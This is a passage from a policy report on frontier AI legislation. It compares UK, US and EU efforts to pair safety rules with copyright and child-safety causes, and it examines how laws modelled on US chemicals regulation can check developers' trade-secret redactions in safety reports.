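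Peers gave way a week later. According to Hogan Lovells, they had won a requirement that the government publish an economic impact assessment within nine months and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The music publishers' association MPA was "deeply disappointed".

Ministers had given two reasons for refusing. They said they could not act before finishing a consultation on copyright, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill passes as Lords' concede*. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that they also argued the requirement belonged in separate AI legislation. That June, the Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright, which would take at least another year.

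Eighteen months later, Britain has neither that bill nor a duty to disclose training data. In its March 2026 copyright report, the government concluded that more work was needed. In August, replying to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it said it was still considering a statutory duty.

Rights holders gained in March when the government stopped preferring a system that would let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), an October letter from the chair of the committee on culture and media, describes relief in the creative industries. But the chair also had to ask which minister was now responsible for the subject.

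Performers have since campaigned for a narrower protection, the right to object to unauthorised AI replicas. Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet joined other actors in asking for this right in November, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute still depends on companies' cooperation, and no law guarantees it access to a model before release. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and independent checks on safety claims. It thought no single approach would be enough and asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together.

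In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that ministers would consider using the regime in another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. They tabled an amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Smith, who opposes the plan, says it came too late for proper scrutiny. Putting the clause in a cyber security bill may also limit its reach. Smith says it could cover a developer that supplies an energy company or a data centre. A chatbot that helps a private user plan a virus might therefore not be covered.

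Ministers had already delayed the narrow version of the AI bill before the decision to add copyright, so that decision alone does not explain why the bill is missing. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government that still cannot agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

The government has also declined to support a safety proposal that did not involve copyright. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban is much more drastic than a testing requirement, so a modest safety bill might have done better. Adding copyright probably prolonged a delay that had begun for other reasons, because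 it tied the bill to a dispute the government still has not settled.

### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They put the ban in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but may contain only provisions that affect the budget. Under the Senate version, states that enforced AI laws therefore risked losing their share of $42 billion in broadband funding, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

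The ban threatened state laws on deepfakes and child safety, as well as two pending bills, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a local reason to object to the ban. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed to stop AI tools from copying artists' voices without consent. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, published by her office, Blackburn praised states for protecting "children, creators, and conservatives". The Nashville radio station WPLN reported that parents whose children had died after online harms also asked senators to remove the ban.

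Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who led the push for the ban, offered Blackburn a compromise. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws, such as those protecting children or limiting deepfakes, according to News From The States. PBS reported that Cruz also added language to protect the ELVIS Act.

None of these accounts mentions an exception for laws on catastrophic risk. If the deal had held, musicians and children would have kept some of their protections, while California and New York might have had to give up their safety bills or risk losing broadband money. The safety bills' allies would have traded away rules they did not need themselves.

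The deal collapsed within days. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language". Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell said it did "nothing to protect kids or consumers" and would shield technology companies from lawsuits and state regulation, according to IAPP. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said the compromise could have passed easily with Blackburn's support.

Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey in proposing to delete the ban altogether, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 on 1 July.

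That margin exaggerates the support for state AI laws. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the ban, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so even Cruz voted to delete it once he had lost. Far fewer senators probably decided the outcome. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans, including Blackburn and Collins, were enough to remove it.

Child safety and music therefore mattered because they influenced a senator whose vote was hard to replace, but other factors also contributed to the result. Blackburn's office says that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban, and they stood to lose both power and broadband money. Putting the ban in the budget also hurt its chances, because some conservatives did not want to vote for a ban on state laws in order to pass the president's tax and immigration bill.

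### Later offers in Congress

By June 2026 Blackburn was leading work on a similar trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Axios reporting, says the White House was negotiating a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or appearance.

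Blackburn may not have changed her mind. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that in 2025 she told the Senate it was "frustrating" that Congress had failed to pass such laws and had left the job to the states. A federal law could satisfy her on children and artists but also block state safety laws without replacing them.

In a House draft published that same month, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, more often than Illinois will require.

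Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed the draft. At least one safety group also thought it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). So the promise of federal audits did not win over everyone who wanted safety rules, and freezing state laws created opponents who might not have objected to audits alone.

By September three senators were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The reported terms include no protection for copyright or likeness.

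An AI safety bill that stands alone can still compete with other causes for a committee's time. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had cancelled a session to consider AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety bills.

Reports on these federal proposals focus more on musicians' voices than on the recordings used to train models. A likeness law lets a singer object to a fake version of her voice, but it doesn't help her find out whether a developer trained on her album or help a safety evaluator learn about the model.

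### The EU's three chapters

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, and companies that sign get more legal certainty than those that don't, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security because the AI Act imposes different duties on different developers. According to the European Commission, the first two chapters address duties under Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, and the third addresses duties under Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. Different authors wrote the chapters. The difference in duties is enough to explain the division without supposing that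 the drafters wanted to protect safety from arguments over copyright.

The division still let companies choose. The European Commission lists more than 20 companies as signatories. The table covers some of the largest developers.

| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
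| Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. It also described requirements outside the safety portion as "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI must still obey the Act's rules on copyright and transparency, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

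xAI accepted the safety commitments but not the copyright ones, which is the best evidence for keeping safety separate. If both had been in a single document, xAI's objections to copyright might have led it to reject the safety commitments too. The gain was limited, though, because Article 55 binds xAI whether or not it signs. Separation also harmed safety by letting xAI avoid the transparency chapter, which contains the form for documenting a model for regulators and business customers.

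Meta did not sign any of the Code's chapters, although it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). His statement did not single out a chapter, so it is unclear whether copyright was the main problem.

Google signed the whole Code despite similar worries. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Code departed from EU copyright law and might expose proprietary information, according to The AI Track's *26 Tech Firms Back EU AI Code as Enforcement Begins*.

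The companies' objection to the copyright chapter had some merit. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* notes that the chapter requires signatories to take steps to stop their models from producing infringing material, although the Act has no rule on what models produce. Some developers were already taking such steps. Signatories must also obey machine-readable opt-outs and keep their crawlers off websites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers.

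Creative industries thought the chapter did far too little. In July 2025 a coalition of European organisations for authors, performers, publishers and producers complained that the Commission had largely ignored their feedback. They said the Code and the template for training-data summaries mainly benefited AI developers.

Their complaint is strongest on enforcement. An author cannot use the chapter to find out whether a developer copied her book, and a promise to respect opt-outs does not help authors whose books a developer has already copied. But a voluntary code could not give authors rights that legislators had left out of the Act.

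Although the Code's three chapters were separate, they came out together, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. A dispute over any one chapter could have delayed the others, though the delay may have had other causes.

### What the comparison can support

American musicians, parents and governors had to agree only that the ban should be dropped, while British peers had to propose a workable disclosure duty and get it past a government with a large majority in the Commons.

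| Case | What the allies wanted | Could the parts be separated? | Apparent effect on safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| British copyright amendments | To add a duty | Yes, the Commons removed it | No AI safety rule at stake; online-safety measures at risk |
| British AI bill | To pass rules on safety and copyright | Ministers chose to combine them | Probably a longer delay |
| US ban on state laws | To block a rule | Cruz tried to, with exceptions | State safety bills could go ahead |
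| EU Code of Practice | To set commitments on three subjects | Yes, by chapter | xAI accepted the safety commitments |

These cases suggest that allies are more dependable when they want to block the same thing than when they have to write a law together, because an opponent can then divide them by offering some of them what they want. They also suggest that safety rules are less likely to be defeated by another dispute if people can accept them separately, but this makes the other parts easier to reject.

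The four cases cannot establish a general rule, because no legislature voted on the same safety bill with and without another cause attached, and a voluntary code is very different from a statute. California offers a closer comparison, since a safety bill, SB 53, passed while a copyright bill, AB 412, stalled. But SB 53 lost its audit requirement even though it had no copyright clause, so keeping a safety bill separate does not protect it from developers' objections.

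Safety rules can become law when they are joined to other causes. The AI Act, for example, passed with duties on both copyright and systemic risk.

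## How can a law check claims of secrecy?

A law can require evidence for a secrecy claim, have an official review it, set an expiry date, let outsiders challenge it, or rule that some safety information can never be secret. The fullest record of such checks comes from US chemicals law. It suggests demanding evidence deters weak claims, and official review catches many others if the agency has enough staff. Outsiders have rarely used their right to challenge claims under that law. California, New York and Illinois make AI developers justify their redactions, but none has a set procedure for overturning a redaction.

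### How older laws combine the devices

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers chemicals made in or imported into the United States, and Congress rewrote its secrecy rules in 2016. An emergency-planning law of 1986 makes factories and other sites report the hazardous chemicals they store and release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles secrecy claims under both laws.

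States have their own rules on fracking, which injects fluid underground to release oil and gas. The European Medicines Agency publishes reports of drug trials, and the European Food Safety Authority publishes studies of products such as pesticides and food additives.

| Rules | Evidence with the claim | Official review | Expiry | Outside challenge | Never secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA before 2016 | Not required for new chemicals after 1982 | About 14 challenges a year by 2005 | None | A request for the information could prompt a review | Health and safety studies, with exceptions |
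| TSCA since 2016 | Required, with exemptions | Names of all marketed chemicals; at least a quarter of other claims that need evidence | Ten years, renewable | Same | Same |
| 1986 emergency-planning law | Required | On EPA's initiative or after a petition | New claim every year for most reports | Public petition | Everything except a chemical's name |
| State fracking rules | Varies; Wyoming requires it | Varies; Wyoming's regulator decides | Usually none | In Texas, landowners, their neighbours and state agencies | In California, the names of the chemicals |
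| EU drug trials | Required | Every proposed redaction | None | Request for documents, then the courts | No fixed class, but the agency presumes most trial data is not confidential |
| EU food-safety studies | Required | Every claim | No fixed date | Request for documents, then the courts | Conclusions about foreseeable effects on health |

### Evidence from the start

Until 1982, EPA made companies justify secrecy when they notified it of a new chemical. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarises an EPA-commissioned study of what happened when the agency dropped this requirement. Companies kept the chemical's name secret in about 70 percent of notices from 1979 to 1982, and in 92 percent by 1990.

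Dropping the requirement was probably not the only cause. Secrecy claims also became more common in a different kind of notice, which warns EPA of a substantial risk. They appeared in 15–18 percent of these notices in 1983–85 and 48 percent in 1990. Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, thinks companies learned that weak claims had no consequences. Companies could often make a claim just by ticking a box, and they faced no penalty if it was false.

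The 1986 law is much stricter than TSCA. A company must explain on a standard form that it has kept the chemical's name secret, that no other law makes the name public, that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not easily identify the chemical by analysing the product. A senior official must certify the claim, and EPA can penalise a frivolous one. In 1988 companies made only 23 claims in more than 70,000 reports on toxic releases, according to Denison. Comparing the two laws overstates the effect of the stricter rules, because under the 1986 law companies can claim secrecy only for a name, and many of the listed chemicals are probably not secret.

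Supporting a secrecy claim with evidence costs companies little. EPA's *Trade Secret Claims for Community Right-to-Know and Emergency Planning (Renewal)* estimates that each claim takes 9.5 hours and costs $583, although the facilities that answered the agency's questions reported spending between nine minutes and four hours.

Even so, claims under the 1986 law have increased. Companies made 849 claims for 2018 to 2020, or 283 a year. In June 2026 EPA estimated the total burden at 7,021 hours a year, according to PRIA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). If EPA still assumes 9.5 hours per claim, that is about 739 claims a year from only 55 facilities. EPA had carried out no complex reviews in the three years before its earlier estimate, so companies had little reason to fear that anyone would test their evidence.

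In 2016 Congress again required companies to support secrecy claims with evidence under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Act exempts several kinds of usually sensitive information from this requirement, including manufacturing processes, customers' names, exact production volumes and the names of chemicals not yet on the market. An AI law could similarly exempt model weights, so officials wouldn't have to review arguments about an obvious secret.

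### Review by an official

Before the reform, EPA rarely challenged a claim. In 2005 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that about 95 percent of new-chemical notices contained something the company called confidential. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. EPA picked the claims it found suspicious, so this doesn't show that nearly all claims were bad.

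A 1990 trial was a slightly better test. EPA challenged every secrecy claim in a large batch of health and safety submissions, and the companies dropped or narrowed every one. One company had hidden its own name and the chemical's because, it said, the health effect in its study was "highly unusual" and it wanted to avoid unnecessary concern. An AI developer could be just as tempted to hide an alarming test result.

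Since 2016, EPA has had 90 days to review each claim that the law requires it to check. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the results for cases received up to 1 April 2025. Some cases contain several claims.

| Final decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 6,483 | 61% |
| Approved in part | 1,168 | 11% |
| Denied in full | 3,042 | 28% |
| Total | 10,693 | 100% |

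Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. EPA was much more lenient at first. The Environmental Defense Fund found that EPA had fully approved 91.3 percent of the first 667 cases and had given the same boilerplate explanation for 608 of them. The later denials may be due to stricter review or a different mix of claims.

EPA has struggled to keep up with its reviews. An earlier edition of its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* shows 7,121 cases waiting in October 2024, up from 5,862 three months before, largely because companies had just filed a new round of regular reports. EPA also had a February 2024 deadline for reviewing the names of chemicals already in use, which it moved to February 2026. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that EPA is falling further behind its deadlines under the act and may lose some of its funding.

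European drug regulators had a similar problem. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency began publishing the trial reports that companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine. Companies justify each redaction they propose, and in the first year the agency rejected most of the commercial ones. In 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, the agency suspended this work because it didn't have enough staff, although the rule had not changed. It resumed the work only in stages.

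### An expiry date

Secrets lose value as competitors catch up. Chemical companies accepted this in principle when their representatives told GAO that renewing claims would not be disruptive if they had at least five years. Congress gave them ten years and did not limit the number of ten-year extensions.

The first claims reached their limit on 22 June 2026. A company that wants an extension must apply at least 30 days before that limit and show why it still needs secrecy. If it does nothing, protection ends without further notice. EPA must review every request and will not release the information until the review is finished, according to its *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), so a backlog extends secrecy. It is too early to know how many claims companies will let lapse.

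Ten years would be far too long for an AI redaction to last, because the methods used to test a model released today may be obsolete in two or three. California, New York and Illinois also require developers to keep redacted information for only five years, so a developer might lawfully delete it before a ten-year redaction expired.

### A right for outsiders to challenge

Under the 1986 law, anyone can petition EPA to disclose a chemical's name. EPA has 30 days to decide whether the company's explanation would justify secrecy if it were true. If so, the company gets another 30 days to supply supporting facts. When EPA prepared its estimate for 2021 to 2023, it counted only two petitions, one in 1989 about a single claim and one in 1990 about ten claims from one facility. State governments can also ask EPA for the secret names, but none had done so by then.

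The lack of petitions doesn't prove that the claims were sound. People living near a factory may not know that they can petition, or may be satisfied with the generic name for the chemical in the public report. Doctors treating someone exposed to the chemical can get its real name from the company, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement.

Fracking rules make secrecy claims harder to challenge. In Texas, only the owner of the land with the well, adjoining landowners and state agencies can bring a challenge, so a university researcher has no right to do so. They have two years after the company reports on the finished well. In Wyoming, environmental groups had to sue for information the regulator had accepted as secret. The state's Supreme Court adopted a narrower definition of a trade secret in 2014 and sent the case back, but a challenge that has to reach the highest court is of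 little use to an ordinary resident.

A right to challenge redactions might work better for AI, because safety researchers already read developers' reports closely and would know which missing details matter. They would still need the developer to mark each redaction and say roughly what it hides.

### Safety information that can never be secret

TSCA has never fully protected health and safety studies from disclosure, yet Denison reports that companies claimed secrecy for more than 20 percent of them in the law's early years, and EPA often accepted the claims. Many claims covered the chemical's name, and a study showing that an unnamed substance causes cancer does little to help workers find out whether they handle it.

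In 2010, EPA decided to generally refuse such claims (EPA, *Confidential Business Information under TSCA*). The next year it released the names of chemicals in 42 studies (Environmental Defense Fund, *EPA's right-to-know effort declassifies the chemicals in 42 health and safety studies*, 2011). EPA didn't need a new statute because the rule had been in place since 1976.

A protected class also leads to disputes about what it covers. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit let EPA exclude some details from its definition of a health and safety study, including the company's name and the name of any laboratory that belongs to the company or is closely affiliated with it. But readers might want to know those names when deciding how far to trust a study.

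The chemical industry won the other half of the case. The court struck down the part of EPA's rule that could make a manufacturer lose its secret because a customer, who knew the chemical only by a code number, had failed to claim secrecy for the name. An AI law should likewise ensure that a developer doesn't lose a valid claim because an auditor or business customer made a mistake.

The EU's food-safety rules, in force since 2021, list what a company may ask to keep confidential, such as its manufacturing process. The company must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Even then, the EU's food-safety authority must publish information that forms part of its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health. The rules followed a long dispute over secret studies of the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2019, an EU court ruled that the authority had wrongly withheld parts of those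 studies.

### Hattingh's proposal for AI

Hattingh wants AI laws to include a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact the same information for another valid reason, such as public safety. Lawmakers could also list what always stays secret, such as model weights, and what a developer must always disclose, such as enough detail about its testing techniques for readers to judge them.

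TSCA already requires EPA to disclose even a valid secret when disclosure is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, without regard to cost. Pennsylvania can require similar disclosures about storage tanks. Hattingh also cites a federal AI liability bill that would have offered developers legal protection in return for publishing safety information and let them redact only secrets unrelated to safety.

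To enforce the exception, he proposes four steps:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the state Attorney General with a justification for each.
2. The Attorney General compares them with the legal standard.
3. If the Attorney General objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer releases the updated document.

Hattingh leaves several choices open, including who has to prove the case, whether officials must review every redaction and whether an independent body should do it instead. His procedure combines evidence with official review. It has no expiry date or public petition, though he notes that federal chemicals law allows petitions.

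He argues that the exception would burden developers very little. They would still decide on the initial redactions, and would have to disclose a secret only if they could find no other way to inform the public. He also wants the exception in place early, before developers can claim under *Monsanto* that they expected secrecy.

### One redaction, from claim to publication

Suppose a state adopts Hattingh's proposal and applies it to the reports developers publish with new models. The company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, redacts this sentence from its report's description of a biological-risk test: "We graded the plans with a new scoring model trained on records of failed laboratory work."

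The company sends the full paragraph to the Attorney General. It explains that only 12 employees know how it trained the scoring model, that all of them signed confidentiality agreements, and that a rival who learned the idea could build its own version within weeks. This is a good trade-secret claim, and under the current laws it would settle the matter.

The Attorney General's office accepts that the method is secret, then asks whether the public needs to know it. In the test, the students using Heron scored 12 points higher than those using a search engine, which is below the company's threshold of 15. But an adviser to the office notices that the result depends on the grading. If the scoring model missed one correct step in five in both groups, the true difference would be 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 points, and Heron would have reached the threshold.

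The public needs to know how accurate the scoring model is, but not how the company trained it. The Attorney General objects to the redaction for that reason.

As a substitute, the company offers to publish a comparison with the grades virologists gave some of the same plans by hand. The new report reads: "We graded the plans with an automated scoring model. On a sample that virologists also graded, it missed 8 percent of correct steps and credited no incorrect ones." The company keeps its secret, and readers can now correct the difference from 12 points to about 13 (12 ÷ 0.92). Heron is still below the threshold, but by less than the company first reported.

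If the company had never compared the scoring model with human graders, it would have to admit this or do the comparison. If it refused to do either, the exception would let the state demand the method itself.

Hattingh's outline sets no deadlines and doesn't say what happens if the company goes to court. If the review took 90 days, as under TSCA, the developer might replace the AI model before it ended. It would be better to publish the redacted report at once and correct it after the review. The company would also need a short period to sue before the state released any of the redacted material, because a court can't undo the disclosure.

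### Do officials have the expertise?

Few of the lawyers in an Attorney General's office could have spotted the problem with Heron's grading. This objection is strongest when officials have to decide which technical details the public needs.

It is weaker when they have to decide whether something is a trade secret. Business disputes ordinarily raise the questions of who knows the information, how the company protects it and whether a rival already has it. The same office could also reject the company's attempt to redact the fact that it had tested only an early version of Heron.

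EPA's experience suggests that the number of reviewers matters as much as their expertise. The agency employs many scientists and still has a backlog, but it receives claims from a whole industry, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. Suppose ten developers each published four reports a year, with ten redactions per report. EPA estimates that a complex review under the 1986 law takes 37 hours and costs $3,334. Reviewing all 400 redactions would then take 14,800 hours, or seven to eight full-time staff, and cost about $1.3 million. Reviews of AI redactions might well take ten times as long and cost $13 million. That is a lot for one state office, but states could share reviewers or charge developers a fee.

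### Is a test method easier to copy than a toxicity result?

In the chemicals dispute, companies argued that a competitor who learned a chemical's name could work out how to make it. EPA answered that the competitor would still need its own expertise, because the name doesn't disclose the process (Environmental Defense Fund, 2010). That answer doesn't work for a new AI test, because the method itself is the secret and a good description may be all a rival's engineers need to copy it.

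Drug and pesticide companies have another protection that AI developers lack. Even when a regulator publishes their studies, the law can stop a rival from using those studies to get its own product approved. AI developers don't need approval to release a chatbot, so a similar rule wouldn't protect them.

The difference from chemicals is still one of degree. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies, stresses that these companies' health and safety studies cost millions of dollars, and objects to EPA's practice of publishing them in full. The objection also covers only the method, because a competitor cannot copy Heron's test from its results, its threshold or the fact that the company used an early version.

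If a rival copied the method, its models might become safer, a benefit that copying a dye or a solvent usually lacks. But a developer that cannot keep its lead may spend less on inventing better tests. This is a good reason to accept a substitute, such as the accuracy figure, whenever one is adequate, and otherwise to let the secrecy claim expire after two or three years.

### Could publication help attackers?

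Some safety findings are dangerous to publish, such as the three wordings that got past Heron's safeguards. A detailed account of the students' mistakes could also help someone avoid them. Hattingh's exception removes only trade secrecy as a ground for redaction, so such material could still be redacted on other grounds.

A developer that loses on trade secrecy could still redact the same sentence in the name of public safety. The state should therefore also ask for evidence of danger, such as who could use the information and for what. The developer could easily provide this for the three wordings but not for the number of students in the test.

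Some information also stays dangerous longer than other information. Once the company has blocked the three wordings in every version of Heron still in use, publishing them may do little harm, unless they also work on other companies' models. A method for making a virus stays dangerous indefinitely, so it would be reckless to let its secrecy expire on a fixed date. TSCA's rules for doctors are a better guide here than its rules for the public. A biologist with a good reason to read the passage could do so under a confidentiality agreement and tell the Attorney General whether the company's published conclusion was sound.

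## Which drafting choices keep a safety provision intact?

A safety provision is most likely to work if it lists the facts a developer must publish, sets a standard format and funds a regulator to check the result. Experience with older disclosure laws supports the format and the regulator most strongly. Support for separating safety from copyright and privacy comes from reasoning and a few examples. The case for shielding safety reports from lawsuits is weakest, because a shield comes at copyright holders' expense and a state's shield would not work against their claims.

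### Why some disclosure laws last

Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, compared six American disclosure systems to find out why some improve while others turn into paperwork. A few well-organised companies or institutions bear the burden of disclosure, but the benefits reach many people who may not know the law exists. A system tends to last if organised groups use the information on the public's behalf, if readers can understand and compare it, and if some disclosers gain from the system.

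A 1959 law made unions report their finances so that members could spot corruption. Members had to visit a government reading room or order copies by post. In 1997 the Labor Department answered only 8,000 requests, although the law covered 13 million members, and most users over the years were academics or businesses. The system barely improved in 40 years. By contrast, national environmental groups supported the reporting of toxic releases by factories, and the number of chemicals covered more than doubled. Six cases are too few to prove that this kind of support made the difference, but it is worth looking for in other disclosure rules.

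Frontier AI laws have some of these advantages. Advocacy groups, including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, sponsored California's SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and Anthropic supported it. But AI laws lack an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

The same three scholars added another condition in a later book chapter, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*. Disclosure suits a problem only if it is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it, because labels would have left children in some places exposed to more lead. Catastrophic AI risk does not meet this condition either. A customer who avoids a dangerous model is no safer from a pathogen that someone else designs with it. At least one reader of a safety report must therefore be a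 regulator who can order changes.

The table lists eight drafting choices and the support for each.

| Choice | Pressure it answers | Likely objectors | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the safety purpose and the readers | Redirection to other uses; free-speech challenges | Groups with other uses for the information | Mostly reasoning |
| List the minimum facts | Vague summaries | Developers | Comparisons of drafts and published summaries |
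| Give each reader different detail | Trade secrets and security | Developers wary of auditors; outside researchers | Reasoning and a few real laws |
| Separate copyright and privacy duties | Disputes over other subjects | Copyright holders who lose leverage | One good example, and reasoning |
| Make clauses severable | Court challenges | Allies who want a package deal | Ordinary legal practice, untested for AI safety laws |
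| Set a standard format | Reports nobody can compare | Developers with unusual tests | Evidence from finance and food labels |
| Fund an enforcer and set large penalties | Profitable silence | Developers | Evidence from several disclosure laws |
| Bar use in unrelated lawsuits | Fear of liability | Copyright holders and trial lawyers | Weak evidence from hospitals |

### Who the report is for and what it must contain

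SB 53 begins with sixteen findings about AI and its risks and requires courts to interpret the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes" (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). If a developer published a two-sentence summary of its tests, the Attorney General could cite the finding that voluntary reports were not "consistent and sufficient" and argue that a summary must contain more. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

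Naming a provision's intended readers can also help defend it against a constitutional challenge. California's defence of AB 2013 rests on the law's usefulness to consumers, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A safety law that names customers among its intended readers could use the same defence.

However, a narrow purpose can reduce support for a law. A union that wants to know about hiring tools, for example, has little reason to campaign for a law about pandemics.

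A purpose clause also can't make companies disclose facts that the law doesn't require, and SB 53 requires only "summaries". A minimum list would name the required facts, such as the result, the threshold and the version of the model tested. Opponents could still try to delete items from the list, but each deletion would be visible in the next draft of the bill, whereas a company can publish a "summary" with little content after the law has passed.

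Opponents can also leave a list of required disclosures unchanged but exempt whole groups from it. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* calls this "gerrymandered transparency" and cites nutrition labeling, which left out fast-food stores and full-service restaurants. A list also does little if nobody enforces it. The EU's template calls for the names of scraped websites, but developers have published summaries without them.

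The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the responsible office consider new reporting and publication requirements. This answers the objection developers will raise, that a list written today will soon be out of date. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the state's act covers.

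Giving different readers different levels of detail reduces some of the pressure on the public list. As first signed, before the 2026 amendment, New York's RAISE Act provided for redacted documents for the public, full ones for officials and a yearly audit. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that developers would have had to keep the auditor's summary report for the life of the model plus five years. Illinois has since adopted audits, which remain contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

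A full confidential report can become an excuse for a thin public one, or for none, as with California's assessments of internal models. Requiring a minimum public disclosure guards against this, so the two choices work best together.

### Keeping other subjects separate

Separate laws can still support each other. One US law makes banks publish data on their mortgage lending. Another, the Community Reinvestment Act, gives community groups a way to use that data to press banks to lend in neglected neighbourhoods. Fung and colleagues found that the second law greatly strengthened the first. Similarly, a copyright law could give authors a right to ask about their books, while a safety law covered tests.

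The EU's Code of Practice is the best AI example of separating safety provisions from copyright provisions. Its separate chapters let xAI accept the safety commitments and refuse the copyright ones. Separation weakens copyright holders' position, because opponents can defeat a copyright bill without touching the safety rules, and California's AB 412 failed as a standalone bill. Authors' groups may therefore prefer a single bill, and legislators who need their support may have to agree to one.

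If a law does combine different duties, drafters can limit the damage from a lawsuit with a severability clause, under which the rest of the law should survive if a court strikes down one part. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both have one. But a court can cut words more easily than it can write new ones. If a single sentence requires both a test score and an opinion about risk, the score may be struck down along with the opinion, so drafters should put them in separate paragraphs. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling shows the benefit of separation, because the judges could leave one kind of emissions report in place while finding another probably unconstitutional.

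Legislators who traded votes to pass a law may want an inseverability clause, which voids the whole law if a court strikes down any part of it. Without one, a court could strike down the provision one side bargained for and leave the other side's in place.

A weaker law could also replace a safety duty. California and New York let developers meet their duty to report incidents by following an approved federal rule. The Illinois General Assembly went further and allowed a federal law to stand in for all of SB 315, but only if that law also requires equivalent independent audits. This condition stops Illinois officials from approving a weak substitute, though Congress could still override the state law.

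### A standard form and a paid enforcer

Financial reporting shows what happens without a standard format. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to set uniform accounting standards in 1934, but the commission left the job to accountants. Until 1963, companies didn't have to disclose which accounting policies they followed. Conglomerates in the 1960s chose methods that made mergers look like instant growth in earnings. It took about 40 years to set up a body with real authority over the standards.

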